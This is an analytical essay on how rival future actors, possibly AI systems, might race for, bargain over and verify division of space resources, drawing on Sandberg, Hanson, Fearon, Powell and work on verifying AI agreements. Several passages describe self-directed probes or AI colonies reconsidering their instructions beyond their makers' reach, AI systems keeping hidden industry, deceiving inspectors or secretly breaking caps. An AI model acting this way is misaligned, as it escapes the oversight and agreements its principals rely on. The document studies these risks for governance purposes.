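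All of these calculations assume that using more energy always makes a probe arrive earlier, which stops being true at some speed. The thin gas between the stars delivers about 150 kilowatts per square metre to a probe travelling at γ = 3, roughly 110 times the strength of sunlight at Earth. Sandberg estimates that a solid cube a metre across would reach the melting point of iron at a γ of about 12, though a long thin probe could go much faster. Dust is a greater danger to lightweight probes. His formula implies that a 2.5-microgram grain could break up a 30-gram probe travelling faster than about 13 per cent of the speed of light, while heavier probes could survive such a grain at much higher speeds.

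Once both sides reach the speed limit, neither can travel faster than the other, and extra wealth buys only extra probes, which Sandberg likens to lottery tickets. If each side's chance of winning a star is proportional to the number of probes it sends there, a side with 60 percent of the wealth at home can expect to win 60 percent of the stars. A low speed limit would therefore help preserve a balance of power, while a high one would favour whichever side was slightly ahead. Nobody knows what the limit is, because it depends on shielding that no one has built.

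A weaker group might also grow stronger on the way. In one of Sandberg's examples, group 1 has 80 per cent of a solar system's resources and heads straight for a target 200 light years away, arriving after 240 years. Group 2 would need 361 years to go there directly, but if it first takes over nearby stars and uses their resources to travel faster, it arrives after 214 years. To arrive first, it must gather resources for at least seven years so that it can travel fast enough, but for no more than 40 so that it doesn't leave for the target too late.

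Sandberg notes that group 1 could have taken the nearby stars itself. Building an industry at each star might also take about 40 years, which would use up the whole margin in a race this short. In a race over millions of light years, a 40-year delay is trivial, and gathering first is clearly better for both.

### How much a race would burn

Speed alone seems unlikely to use up much of what the racers are competing for. By Sandberg's formula, the mass of one solar system would be enough to send about 54,000 tonnes of probe to each of 10²² stars at a γ of 3.7, though he prints a tenth of that figure, apparently by mistake. A group that needed more energy to go faster would have to harvest a larger region, but the region's radius would grow only roughly as the cube root of γ. Even an implausible γ of 100 million would require a region only 464 times as wide as a γ of 2 would.

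In a later online exchange about Hanson's paper, two sides disagreed on this point. One argued that actors can send vast numbers of probes at close to top speed using a tiny share of their resources, and that using more brings no worthwhile gain. The other replied that each rival must go slightly faster than the last, that the energy required rises without limit, and that fuel for stopping adds to it, so racers would end up using almost all their resources.

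The table of energy requirements supports the first side, at least on speed. If an actor sent forty probes to each of 4.1 billion galaxies at 0.999c, each delivering a one-tonne payload with a perfect rocket, the launches would take about 1.2 years of the Sun's total output. The next speed in the table would raise this to around 12 years of output, still a few billionths of the energy the Sun has yet to emit.

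Competing for new territory can waste resources that an agreement would save. Suppose two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for another of the same size, and each wins a share proportional to what it spends. Each does best by spending half of what it owns if the other does the same. They split the new galaxy evenly and finish with three quarters of a galaxy each. If they had agreed to split it without spending anything, each would have a whole galaxy.

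This example assumes that extra spending always wins a larger share, which might be true if rivals had to fight for every system with escorts and warships. But if the first probe to land can hold a system, extra probes are useful only until one is almost certain to arrive, and both sides would stop spending long before they had used up half a galaxy. The speed at which an actor can extract a star's energy also matters. An actor limited to starlight could use all of the Sun's output for a thousand years and consume only about a five-millionth of its remaining total. Only direct conversion of matter into energy would allow a race to consume a large part of a galaxy quickly. One participant who had studied the question once thought that uncoordinated settlement would probably squander most of a galaxy, but later put the chance at about 30 per cent.

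In Sandberg's view, groups that lose contact before settling any ground rules could waste a great deal, so he does not treat launches that need few resources as a reason to let everyone expand as they like. He cites an estimate that using resources too early, instead of waiting for the far future, could reduce the value obtained from them by a factor of 10³⁰.

### Whether values affect who wins

In Hanson's model, colonists who care only about speed occupy the frontier. Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that colonists with other goals could keep up with them while giving up almost nothing. Assadi writes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that this is the earliest argument of its kind he knows of.

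Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilisations that begin to expand at about the same time. One wants only to spread as fast as it can, while the other wants the stars to support people with rich and happy lives. The second can copy the first until its probes reach the farthest galaxies within range, and only then start using resources for the lives it values. Its probes must carry instructions for this later stage, but a probe already needs a huge store of designs and star charts, so the instructions might add a billionth to the data and slow the probe by a trillionth. By the time the pure expanders had covered 10 billion light years, the others would be less than four light days behind, which would matter far less than chance differences in routes and collisions.

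In an endless universe, even a tiny handicap would be decisive, because the faster side would eventually surround the slower one. Cosmic expansion prevents this by limiting how far anyone can go. Shulman also expected digital colonists to preserve their original aims much better than living things preserve their genes, since they can compare copies and correct errors. The pressure to burn resources for speed falls as the empty systems run out, so the second civilisation could stop burning them well before the end and keep what it had.

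This is Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption applied to interstellar expansion, and it works best for values that concern what happens after the race. An actor that wants something during the race is at a disadvantage. Suppose A and B each have 50 units in Sandberg's model and each turn 10 into probes, but B keeps 15 back so that its people can live well during the race. B's probes then reach 1,000 light years 23 years after A's, and B loses every contested star unless both sides have hit the speed limit. An actor that refused to dismantle planets or release self-copying machines would also be at a disadvantage.

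Probes may be easier to make patient than people, but error correction protects their instructions only from accidental changes. A colony intelligent enough to run an industry might also be able to reconsider its instructions, and after a few million years its home civilization could do little about it.

### Defence between stars

Even a patient civilisation needs to hold what it has settled until it can use it. Assadi describes an "evolutionary future" that competition produces although almost nobody would have chosen it. A world government, strong agreements among rivals or a strong advantage for defenders might prevent this. If no one can take a settlement by force, those who run it can ignore their competitors and live as they please. Assadi's example is the Andaman Islanders, some of whom still live by hunting and gathering. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers across the continents, but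 for a long time they could not reach the most remote islands. In tens of billions of years, cosmic expansion may isolate groups of galaxies from one another even more completely.

Hanson gives an economic reason to expect such an advantage sooner. He argues that sending seeds between stars costs so much that even a moderately developed colony could defend itself for less than an invader would spend on capturing it. The first to develop a star system could therefore hold it indefinitely. The long-run division of space would then depend mainly on who was at the frontier and how many of them chose to stay behind and settle.

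An attacker that only wants to destroy has a much easier task, because a weapon does not have to stop. One kilogram at 0.9c strikes with the energy of about 28 million tonnes of TNT. Light from the launch would arrive before the weapon, so defenders who saw it would have about 111 years of warning for an attack from 1,000 light years away, but less than six months for one from four light years. Collectors in a swarm could move aside in that time, but a planet could not. Hanson accepts that attackers might have enough resources to build such weapons. The weapons would not let one actor take over another's stars, but they could force everyone to devote substantial resources to hiding and dispersal, which is the kind of competitive pressure that strong defence was supposed to remove.

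Distance also gives little protection against information. *Space settlement and the time of perils* points out that a misaligned AI or a harmful ideology could spread between settlements at the speed of light, even if no weapon could reach them. A settlement could ignore all outside signals, but then it would learn nothing from anyone else. It would still have no defence against some physical dangers. *What to do in a vulnerable universe* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord on vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything it reached. If someone could trigger it, each additional independent settlement would be another place where it might start.

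Assadi does not claim that defence will win out, and adds that it would help only actors willing to give up consumption now for benefits in the very distant future.

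## Bargaining theory: whether rivals could agree on a division and keep to it

Rivals who cannot rely on speed or strong defences to secure a share of new resources could instead try to agree on how to divide them. Political scientists have long modelled such bargains between states. In these models, two sides divide something valuable, and either may go to war if it dislikes the terms. Each side is a single actor that calculates its interests, an assumption that describes governments only roughly and might fit some AI systems better.

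### Why a deal can fail

The political scientist James Fearon asks why rivals go to war at all. Fighting is destructive, so both sides should prefer a settlement that gives them what they expect to win by fighting, without the losses. Suppose A and B dispute 100 units of resources, A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and fighting would destroy 10 units of each side's resources. A can expect 50 units from war and B can expect 30, so any peaceful division that gives A between 50 and 70 units is better for both. Such a range exists whatever the odds, and it widens as war becomes more destructive.

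A war between rational rivals needs a more specific explanation than greed or the lack of a world government. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) considers three: private information, an inability to make binding commitments, and goods that cannot be divided.

Private information can leave no division that both sides prefer to war. If B wrongly believes that it has a 65 per cent chance of winning, it expects 55 units from war while A expects 50, and no division of 100 units satisfies both. Talking may not correct the mistake, because each side gains by exaggerating its strength. In a race for resources, an actor might also understate its strength so that its rivals do not notice how quickly its industry is doubling.

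But ignorance explains long wars poorly. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, cites Fearon's later finding that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. After five years of fighting, each side usually had a good idea of the other's strength. Powell also points out that Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it learned more about Hitler's aims.

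Some goods are hard to divide. For example, two actors might both want the innermost orbits around the Sun, where nobody can shade their collectors. Fearon doubts that this often causes wars, since one side can compensate the other with something else, or they can take turns. Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility is never a separate cause. If one actor had a 60 per cent chance of winning the orbits in a war, the two could draw lots with the same odds and avoid the losses of a war. But the loser of the draw might refuse to give up the orbits.

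Erik Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin landed heads. The theory can be used to identify dangerous situations, but not to predict which of them will end in war.

### A preventive war between well-informed rivals

A commitment problem arises when a deal would benefit both sides but one of them will later have a reason to break it and the power to do so. Powell shows how this can cause war even if both sides know everything about each other.

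Suppose A and B share resources that yield 1 unit per period, and both value a unit next period at 0.9 of a unit now. The whole stream is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10 units. B has a 0.5 chance of winning a war this period, but A is growing so fast that B's chance will drop to 0.1 next period and stay there. The winner takes the whole stream, and each side loses 1 unit by fighting.

1. If B fights today, it can expect 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 units.
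2. If B waits, A can expect 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 units from a war tomorrow, so A will not settle for less than 8 then.
3. That leaves B at most 2 of tomorrow's 10 units, even if B gets everything the two sides save by avoiding war. Those 2 units are worth 1.8 today.
4. If A also gives B the whole of today's output, waiting is worth 1 + 1.8 = 2.8 units to B.

B therefore attacks, although the war wastes 2 units and a permanent equal split would give each side 5. A would promise an equal split, but B knows that A could later get more by force, so B can't rely on the promise.

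How far B's chances will fall determines whether A can buy peace:

| B's chance of winning from tomorrow | Most that B can get by waiting | B's better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.4 | Wait |
| 0.3 | 4.6 | Wait, if A gives up enough |
| 0.2 | 3.7 | Attack |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | Attack |

Whether B attacks also depends on how fast its chance of victory falls. If the chance took two periods to reach 0.1, waiting would be worth at most 3.5 units and B would still attack. If it took three, waiting would be worth up to 4.2 units, so A could barely prevent an attack by giving B all the output in the meantime. Between states, a shift from even odds to nine to one would usually take decades. If industry doubled every month and the odds of victory matched each side's share of industry, a 14-week lead would be enough to give one side nine-to-one odds.

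Powell finds the same mechanism where attackers have an advantage. A side that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden loss of power. If both sides are very patient and war destroys 20 per cent of what they are fighting over, peace breaks down when striking first instead of second raises a side's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. Energy beams that could destroy a rival's beams in one attack might easily give an advantage that large.

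Peace can also fail when nobody's power is changing, because deterrence costs money every year and a war might end that expense. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war". In Powell's model, at least one of two very patient sides prefers war if fighting would destroy a smaller fraction of their combined resources than the two together spend on defence. For example, if each side spends 12 per cent of the combined total on its forces, together they spend 24 per cent, so at least one would prefer a war that destroyed 20 per cent. An agreement that lets both spend less on weapons would therefore save money and make peace more durable.

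### When the prize makes its owner stronger

In Powell's example, A's growth comes from outside the bargain, whereas in a race for energy and territory, a rival's growth comes from the resources being bargained over. An actor that gets more collectors can build more factories and weapons, and can then demand still more. Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996) analyses this problem.

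In his model, two states together hold all the territory. In each round, one of them proposes a new division and the other accepts it or goes to war. The odds of victory depend on how much territory each held in the round before. If small changes in territory cause only small changes in the odds, there is no war, even though each concession by the weaker state leads to further demands. Each time, the stronger state takes only as much as the other would rather give up than fight over.

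Suppose A makes all the proposals, A and B start with half the territory each, and war costs and discounting are the same as before. Fearon's equations then give these results:

| Gain in A's chance of victory per extra percentage point of territory | A's share after 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 25 rounds | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 51.8% | 62% | 68% | A stable split of 70 to 30 |
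| 1 point | 51.0% | 60% | 75% | A has everything after 50 rounds |
| 2 points | 50.5% | 57% | 95% | A has everything after 26 rounds |

In the last row, A begins with the smallest slices because B has the most to lose from each concession and resists harder. Each slice then weakens B more, so the slices grow. In the first row, B loses territory faster than it loses strength, so it soon has enough power relative to its holdings to refuse further demands.

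B disappears in two of the three cases without any fighting, so agreement does not guarantee that a balance of power will last. Whether it lasts depends on how strongly the odds of war respond to resources, and estimates of attack and defence in space are too uncertain to determine which row applies.

The result does not depend much on A's right to make every proposal. Fearon shows that for almost any bargaining procedure, provided the shares keep moving in one direction, a strong defence leads the parties towards a roughly equal division. If attack is strong, a clearly unequal initial division ends with the weaker side nearly eliminated, while a nearly equal one may last, depending on the procedure. Fearon conjectures that it would last if every change needed both sides' consent.

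It is harder for an actor to insist that rivals get its consent before they take unclaimed resources. In Fearon's model, B can see that it is losing territory. An actor that builds collectors in empty space takes nothing from B, so B could withhold consent only by threatening war over a place it had never owned.

In the model, war becomes possible again when a small gain causes a jump in power. Fearon's examples are mountain ranges, rivers and the Golan Heights. In space, an equivalent might be the first base that could survive without supplies from Earth, since its owner would have much less to fear from retaliation. B might fight to prevent that last step after tolerating all the earlier ones. Powell calculates that if war destroys a fraction d of the resources, the jump usually has to be at least d/(1 − d) for war to occur, or 25 percentage points when war destroys 20 per cent. A smaller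 jump can be enough if the side demanding more also makes all the proposals.

Patience makes the problem worse when resources come in indivisible units. A very patient actor, such as an AI system that cared about the distant future almost as much as the present, may refuse to give up even one small asteroid because the consequences would last forever. Fearon finds that in this case near-equality and extreme inequality are both peaceful, while moderate inequality leads to war. A balance could therefore be most fragile when one side has begun to pull ahead but is not yet dominant.

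### Limiting power instead of dividing output

If a shift in power would cause a war, rivals could negotiate about the shift. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a rising state does not give up some of the weapons or growth that frighten its rival. He proves that two sides never fight in a model where they can bargain over the sources of their power as well as over the prize.

In the worked example, an expansion cap that kept B's chance of winning at 0.5 would have this effect. In every period, war would be worth 4 units to each side and an equal split 5, so neither would gain by attacking. B would not have to trust A's promise about the future division, because A would never become strong enough to profit from breaking it. B would still have to trust A to obey the cap, or be able to detect a violation in time.

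A would also gain, but only if B would otherwise attack. If B stayed passive, A could split today's output equally, keep growing, and take everything from tomorrow on. That would be worth up to 9.5 units to A, compared with 5 under the cap. A therefore has a strong reason to accept the cap if B's threat to attack is credible, and an equally strong reason to cheat if it can do so secretly.

Chadefaux describes several conditions under which bargaining over power fails:

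- **Some kinds of power are hard to give up.** A state cannot hand over experience or knowledge, although it can make up for them by giving up more ships or factories. An AI system that has discovered a better way to build robots faces the same difficulty.
- **The prize is also a source of power.** Giving up growth then means giving up the things the growth was for. If the rising side also cares less about the future than its rival does, it may refuse concessions now that would be repaid later.
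- **There is a third party.** If B disarms to reassure C, it becomes weaker against A. Two AI blocs could hardly cap their growth while a third kept expanding. Chadefaux leaves out alliances, which might help.
- **Leaders change.** A successor may not honour the deal. For AI systems, the equivalent is a developer who retrains the system, or a system that builds a successor with different aims.

### Shares, caps and compensation

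The main kinds of agreement that rivals could reach about unclaimed resources include share agreements, expansion caps, and proportional growth with compensation. Under the last of these, everyone may grow as fast as they can, but whoever gets ahead gives the others enough to restore the agreed ratio.

| Agreement | What it settles | If one side grows unexpectedly fast | If someone makes a major discovery |
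|---|---|---|---|
| Share agreement | Final ownership | It fills its share early and can threaten the other's | One share may become much more valuable |
| Expansion cap | The speed at which power can shift | The gap is limited but can still widen | A side may gain power without growing |
| Proportional growth with compensation | The ratio between the sides | It owes a larger payment | It may be strong enough to refuse payment |

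The simplest agreement gives each side a fixed share, but it doesn't cover the years before the shares are full. Suppose A and B each have 1 unit of industry and a right to expand to 500. A's industry doubles every 8 months and B's every year. A reaches 500 units after six years, when B has only about 64. B will catch up three years later if A leaves it alone, but A starts those three years with about eight times B's industry and could take B's half. Both sides could foresee this, so B might attack early even though the agreed division is fair.

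An expansion cap deals with these middle years directly. Patient rivals would lose little by accepting one, since even a century's delay would put only a tiny fraction of the reachable galaxies out of range. But a cap does not guarantee that the slower side keeps up. If both may double once a year but B takes 16 months, A will be twice B's size after four years. A new invention could also let A get twice as much computing or firepower from the same energy without breaking the cap. And when the cap ends, the rivals still have to decide who owns what.

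Compensation works best when surprises are small. If A grows from 100 units to 150 while B grows from 100 to 110, A gives B 20 units and both have 130. Neither has to predict growth. However, A keeps only half of any extra growth, so it has less reason to make the effort, and B can live off A's work. A large surprise is more dangerous because B may have no way to collect what it is owed. If A leaps to 1,000 units while B stays at 100, A owes 450 units to a rival a tenth of its size. Frequent transfers reduce this risk by keeping each debt small, and sharing inventions as they appear would reduce it further.

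Rivals could combine these approaches by fixing final shares, capping growth until everyone had a secure foothold in space, and using compensation to correct small imbalances. They would then have to enforce all three.

Shares also need to be based on a measure that nobody can manipulate. Forethought discusses this problem for votes in a multinational AGI project. If each citizen had one vote, a country could gain power by growing its population very quickly, for instance by creating digital citizens, so Forethought recommends giving each country a fixed weight. It admits that the weights could eventually become badly out of proportion to the populations. Shares of the solar system would have the same problem, and an AI system could copy itself far faster than a country could raise children.

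Forethought also suggests making the project's governance temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate after some years. This would allow for surprises, but it would suit space resources less well, because each side would race to strengthen its bargaining position before the new talks.

The note argues that countries outside the project should receive major benefits and credible reassurance that the project will respect their sovereignty. In the worked example, A gives B everything it has today and B still attacks, so benefits alone may not be enough.

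### Rivals who want different things

Different values can make a division easier. Suppose A wants energy around the Sun and B cares mainly about distant galaxies. A values the whole solar system at 80 and the galaxies at 20, while B's values are the reverse. If they split both equally, each gets 50. If A takes the solar system and B the galaxies, each gets 80.

Rivals can gain in a similar way if they differ in how soon they want to use energy. An impatient actor could use most of it for the first thousand years and leave more for a patient one afterwards. Rivals may also care about different materials, or about what the other does with its share. If B strongly objects to one of A's planned uses of a star, and that use matters little to A, A can give it up in exchange for something it wants more.

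Trades like the one above are risky because almost every long-term goal requires energy and industry first. If A gets the solar system, it also gets the power to stop B from ever reaching the galaxies, so B would be wise to launch its probes before handing over its share. A patient actor that lends energy faces the same risk, because the borrower will have grown stronger by the time the debt is due. Trades are safest when they involve things that bring no military advantage, or when both sides deliver at the same time.

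Whether rivals can agree on a division also depends on how much they value additional resources. An actor with linear values considers 200 stars exactly twice as good as 100. For an actor with diminishing returns, each additional star adds less than the one before. Suppose A and B could split 100 units equally or fight a war that destroys 10 units and leaves the winner with the other 90. If A has a 60 per cent chance of winning and linear values, it expects 54 units from war, so it rejects the equal split. If A's satisfaction grew only with the square root of its resources, it would value the war the same as a guaranteed 32 units or so, and it would accept the split.

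A linear actor can settle without fighting, but it will demand a large share. If A is linear and B has square-root values, B would accept as little as 15 units to avoid a war, and A might get 85. The wide range of possible deals makes peace more likely, but the side with more to fear from war could end up with very little. Over many rounds, the actors that care most about quantity might collect most of the resources without fighting.

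### Drexler's argument from abundance

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, has argued that the prospect of great abundance favours compromise. If technology can make everyone enormously richer, people can get most of what they want without taking it from others, and a fight would put those gains at risk. He calls such an outcome "Paretotopia", after Pareto improvements, which are changes that make some people better off and nobody worse off.

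The argument is clearest for an actor that values each doubling of its resources equally. Suppose two such actors each have 1 unit of resources. They can share the new resources equally, or fight a war in which the winner takes all the new resources and the loser keeps its 1 unit. Fighting neither uses up nor destroys any resources.

| Growth in total resources | Doublings from an equal share | Doublings from winning | Chance of victory that justifies fighting | Same chance for a linear actor |
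|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.0 | 1.6 | 63% | 50% |
| 1,000 times | 10.0 | 11.0 | 91% | 50% |
| 1 billion times | 29.9 | 30.9 | 97% | 50% |

If resources increase a billionfold, winning adds only one doubling to the thirty the actor could have had peacefully. An actor like this would be foolish to fight for more unless almost certain to win.

The argument fails for the linear actor in the last column, which values twice as many resources twice as much. Abundance therefore does not discourage it from gambling. Most people's wish for comfort has strongly diminishing returns, but an ambition to fill as many stars as possible with something valuable does not. Nobody knows which kind of values powerful AI systems would have, and a single linear actor could be enough to start a race.

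Abundance also does little to stop preventive war. B may be content with its half but still attack because it expects A to take that half later. Drexler's argument would give B reason to hold back only if B also knew that A had diminishing returns, or if A could commit to leaving B's half alone.

### How AI systems might bind themselves

In the worked example, A could keep the peace by giving B all of today's output and a third of all later output, which would make waiting worth 4 units to B. Without a binding commitment, B can count on only a fifth of later output, so a commitment device has to make up the difference. Researchers have proposed several devices that might be possible for AI systems but are not available to governments.

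One way to make an agreement hold is to let the parties read each other's code. In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz described what he called program equilibrium, in which players submit computer programs that can read one another before they act. Suppose A and B both submit this rule: "Obey the cap if the other program is identical to this one; otherwise expand." Neither can gain by submitting a different program, because the other's program would detect the difference and expand too. But two programs with the same purpose and different wording would fail to cooperate. In 2014 Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and colleagues designed programs that instead look for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperate if they find one.

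These results apply to short programs with simple choices. Today's AI systems consist of huge collections of numbers, and nobody can prove how one will behave in every situation. Even if someone could, A would still have to show that the code it disclosed was the code it was running, and that it had no other systems or factories elsewhere. Inspection could also reveal weaknesses that B could exploit in an attack. Negotiators that forget what they have seen, as Forethought envisages, might reduce this danger.

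Conditional commitments require less insight into how a system thinks. A could build machinery that automatically sends B its third of the output, or that shuts down A's own factories if they exceed the cap. B could commit to retaliate if, and only if, A violates the agreement. Each party then has to inspect only the other's mechanism and be sure that the other cannot remove it after becoming stronger.

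The ability to make firm commitments can itself cause conflict. Daniel Kokotajlo described this in 2019 as "commitment races". If A can commit irrevocably to accepting no less than 70 per cent, B's best response is to accept the remaining 30. B therefore wants to commit first, perhaps before it has thought carefully. If both commit to 70 per cent at the same time, they fight over a division that either would have been willing to negotiate before committing. Rivals could avoid this by agreeing on a procedure before anyone makes demands, but both would have to refrain from committing until they had agreed.

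A more radical idea is to merge goals. Wei Dai suggested in 2019 that AI systems with different values might jointly build a successor that pursues a weighted combination of their aims, then hand it their resources. In the earlier trade, such a successor would use the solar system for A's purposes and the galaxies for B's. Neither original system would remain, so neither could grow strong enough to break the deal.

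Merging is also difficult. Both sides must be certain that the successor has the agreed goals, which requires a solution to the alignment problem that each can check. Either could keep a hidden reserve of industry. They must also agree on how much weight the successor gives each side's goals, and their present power will influence those weights as much as it would influence any other division. If their values are linear, the weights may not produce matching shares of resources. Suppose A and B want the same resources and the successor adds up their satisfaction with weights of 51 and 49. It gets the highest total by giving everything to A, so the two would have to write the actual shares into its goals.

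Any of these devices would have to be in place before power shifts. Today, A would agree to bind itself to give B 4 units, because it would keep 6 and a war would leave it with 4. From tomorrow, the same deal would give A two thirds of the stream, worth about 6.7 units, while a war would be worth 8, so A would no longer agree to it.

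## Calculations of detection and response: whether limits on expansion could be enforced

An agreement on shares or caps lasts only if the other parties can notice a violation, agree that it is one, and reverse it before the violator grows too strong. Breakout time is the time from the start of a violation until the others can no longer reverse it. Acting late is dangerous. In Sytsma's model for RAND, even strong controls usually failed when the leader was far ahead and its AI progress reinforced itself.

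### How much time the others have

Suppose A and B have equal industries and agree to stop growing. If A secretly resumes growing with a doubling time of T, then after a delay d its industry is 2^(d/T) times as large as B's, by the same formula as for a head start.

Breakout time also depends on how large a lead A needs. In the earlier bargaining example, an equal split was worth 5 units to A and a war was worth 10p − 1, where p is A's chance of winning. A would therefore rather fight than return to the agreement once p exceeds 60 per cent. If each side's chance of winning equals its share of industry, A reaches this point when it is 1.5 times B's size, after 0.585 doubling times.

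| Doubling time | A's size relative to B's after 12 months | Time until A is 1.5 times B's size |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.4 | 14 months |
| 1 year | 2 | 7 months |
| 8 months | 2.8 | under 5 months |
| 4 months | 8 | 10 weeks |
| 1 month | 4,096 | 18 days |

The time in the last column has to cover all three steps. If industry doubles every year, and B needs two months to establish that A has cheated and three more to shut down the extra factories, inspectors must check A's sites at least every two months. If industry doubles every month and each of those two steps takes a week, they must check at least every four days.

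A cap that allows some growth leaves less to gain by cheating than a complete freeze does. If both sides may double every two years and A secretly doubles every year, the breakout time is 14 months, compared with seven under a freeze. A freeze is easier to check, however, because any growth violates it.

On the same assumptions, increasing the number of equal parties from two to ten would only double the breakout time, even if all the others joined forces against a violator. Each party would hold a tenth of the prize instead of half, so it would have more to win by cheating and would accept worse odds.

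The easiest response is for everyone else to abandon the cap too. This stops the gap from widening but does not close it.

### Declared sites and hidden ones

Monitors have to check known sites and search for hidden ones. These tasks have very different deadlines because a known factory complex that breaks its cap is already large, whereas a hidden one usually has to start small.

Suppose A keeps its declared industry at the cap but builds a hidden site a thousandth of that size. The site must grow to half the size of A's declared industry before A is 1.5 times as large as B. That takes nine doublings, or nine years at one doubling a year and nine months at one a month. If B's search reliably finds any site once it reaches 1 per cent of A's declared industry, B has between five and six doublings left to act. The search can therefore be much slower than the checks on known sites, as long as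 it misses nothing above a certain size.

On Earth, a site with 1 per cent of a bloc's industry would be hard to hide because it would use so much energy. If two blocs shared humanity's present energy supply equally, the site would use about 95 gigawatts, roughly the output of 95 large nuclear reactors. Solar panels averaging 50 watts per square metre would have to cover about 1,900 square kilometres to supply it. All of that energy would have to leave the site as heat, even if the factories were underground.

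The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes, on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that states could verify many kinds of agreement on AI without speculative technology, and that with serious effort they could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years. One scheme would need special-purpose monitoring hardware in those data centres and a separate data centre that all sides had checked.

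*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares two ways to track AI chips. Physical inspections could begin at once but require access to the buildings, while mechanisms on the chips could report their location remotely. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats satellite images as one independent check among several.

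This research concerns computing. Self-replicating industry is harder to count, because a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, while thousands of factories make motors, steel and solar panels. Counting chips might still provide an indirect check, because an industry without human workers needs computing to run its robots. A bloc that declared enough chips for ten million robots would have trouble operating a hundred million, unless it found a way to run more robots on each chip.

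### What observers could see in space

Rocket launches are bright, and states already monitor them for warning of missile attacks. Forethought notes that putting thousands of tonnes of debris into orbit would be hard to do quickly or secretly, which makes an agreement against it relatively easy to monitor. The same should apply to launching that much industrial equipment.

A smaller shipment might attract less attention. The Mercury plan starts with one square kilometre of collectors, which would have a mass of about 3,900 tonnes at the density Armstrong and Sandberg use, but only about 8 tonnes if made of the thin films they expect. One large rocket could carry the films, but not the mining machines as well. Parties would therefore need to inspect cargo before launch, because they could learn little from counting rockets.

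Some people think a builder could escape notice after launch. One writer on space governance argues that a company or country could pass off the early stages of a Dyson swarm as asteroid mining, or work on the far side of the Sun, out of view from Earth. Thin collectors can also be hard to see with telescopes on Earth. The same writer estimates that a rival who noticed four years late might have to spend $40 billion to match a start that cost $500 million. But he gives only about a 20 per cent chance that anyone could hide such a project, and thinks it would not stay hidden for long.

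A reader replied that most of the necessary technology does not exist, and that developing it quickly would take a research effort larger than the Apollo programme, which is "the opposite of discreet". This objection is good for the near future but weaker if AI systems do the research inside a data centre and several actors already have industry in space.

Large solar collectors are also physically hard to hide. A square kilometre of collectors intercepts as much sunlight as an asteroid 1.1 kilometres across, and most of that energy eventually leaves as heat. Astronomers have catalogued most of the asteroids of that size that come near the Earth, although this took decades and their searches are less effective close to the Sun. A swarm near Mercury that delivered as much power as humanity now uses would cover about 6,300 square kilometres and intercept as much light as an asteroid 90 kilometres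 across.

If observers could reliably detect the swarm at 100 square kilometres, they would have six doublings of warning before it reached 6,400 square kilometres. That is four years if the swarm doubles every eight months, but only six months if it doubles every month.

The far side of the Sun is hidden only from observers near Earth. In 2011 NASA's two STEREO spacecraft reached opposite sides of the Sun and together could see its whole surface at once. A few telescopes spread along Earth's orbit around the Sun could watch the inner solar system in the same way. Rivals would have to place them there before they were needed, and each would want control of at least one.

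### Agreeing that it is a violation

Asteroid mining is a more serious problem, because observers could see all the equipment and still not know what it was for. Mining and building a swarm both require solar panels, refineries and robots. If industry in space doubled every eight months, a mining company that used its equipment to gain a five-year lead would have about 180 times as much industry as a late starter.

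AI agreements are similarly hard to verify. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) proposes an international body to monitor AI development, but acknowledges that the body would struggle to distinguish harmless activity from dangerous activity.

An agreement could limit something measurable, so that nobody would need to prove what a builder intended. For example, it might allow each party no more than 50 square kilometres of collectors beyond Earth orbit, whatever it used them for. Honest miners would object, and the parties would have to revise the limit as collectors became more efficient.

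The parties must also decide how much doubt they can tolerate. In the nuclear test-ban talks, the two sides demanded different numbers of inspections, according to an article in War on the Rocks, which publishes military analysis. The numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government was politically willing to accept, and neither came from a seismologist. In a race with monthly doubling, a similar dispute could easily last longer than the breakout time.

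### The delay of signals and ships

Light takes about four hours to reach Neptune, so news of a violation there and an order to stop it would take about eight hours in total. Even if industry doubled every month, the violator would grow by less than 1 per cent in that time. Signal delay alone would prevent enforcement only at distances of about nine light days or more if industry doubled monthly, or three and a half light months or more if it doubled yearly, and the planets are much closer than either.

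Ships are far slower. One travelling at 100 kilometres a second would take about 17 months to reach Neptune, and an industry that doubled every month would be roughly 100,000 times as large by the time the ship arrived. Parties that expect fast growth therefore need to have inspectors, and some means of stopping the machines, already in place near every site where others are allowed to build.

Exchanging signals with a star four light years away takes eight years. An industry there that doubled every year would grow 256-fold before the first order arrived in response, so nobody could enforce a cap there from home.

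### Inspectors, hostages and reserves

Permanent inspectors at every site would cut the time needed to notice a violation to hours. Inspectors that only observe and report could hardly become the dominant power. However, the host might deceive them or take control of their equipment, and it would fear that they will pass on secrets or the locations of targets. Each party could install its own instruments that report only whether the site is within its cap. Instruments of several independent designs would be harder to fool, although one trick might work on all of them.

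Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes an agreement that relies on retaliation instead of a separate enforcer. The parties grow in proportion, watch each other, and respond to small violations with small punishments. This requires that each side can observe the other's strength, that no single violation is decisive, and that both care enough about future cooperation. The author worries that the arrangement could be too fragile, because someone might secretly amass the technology needed to break away.

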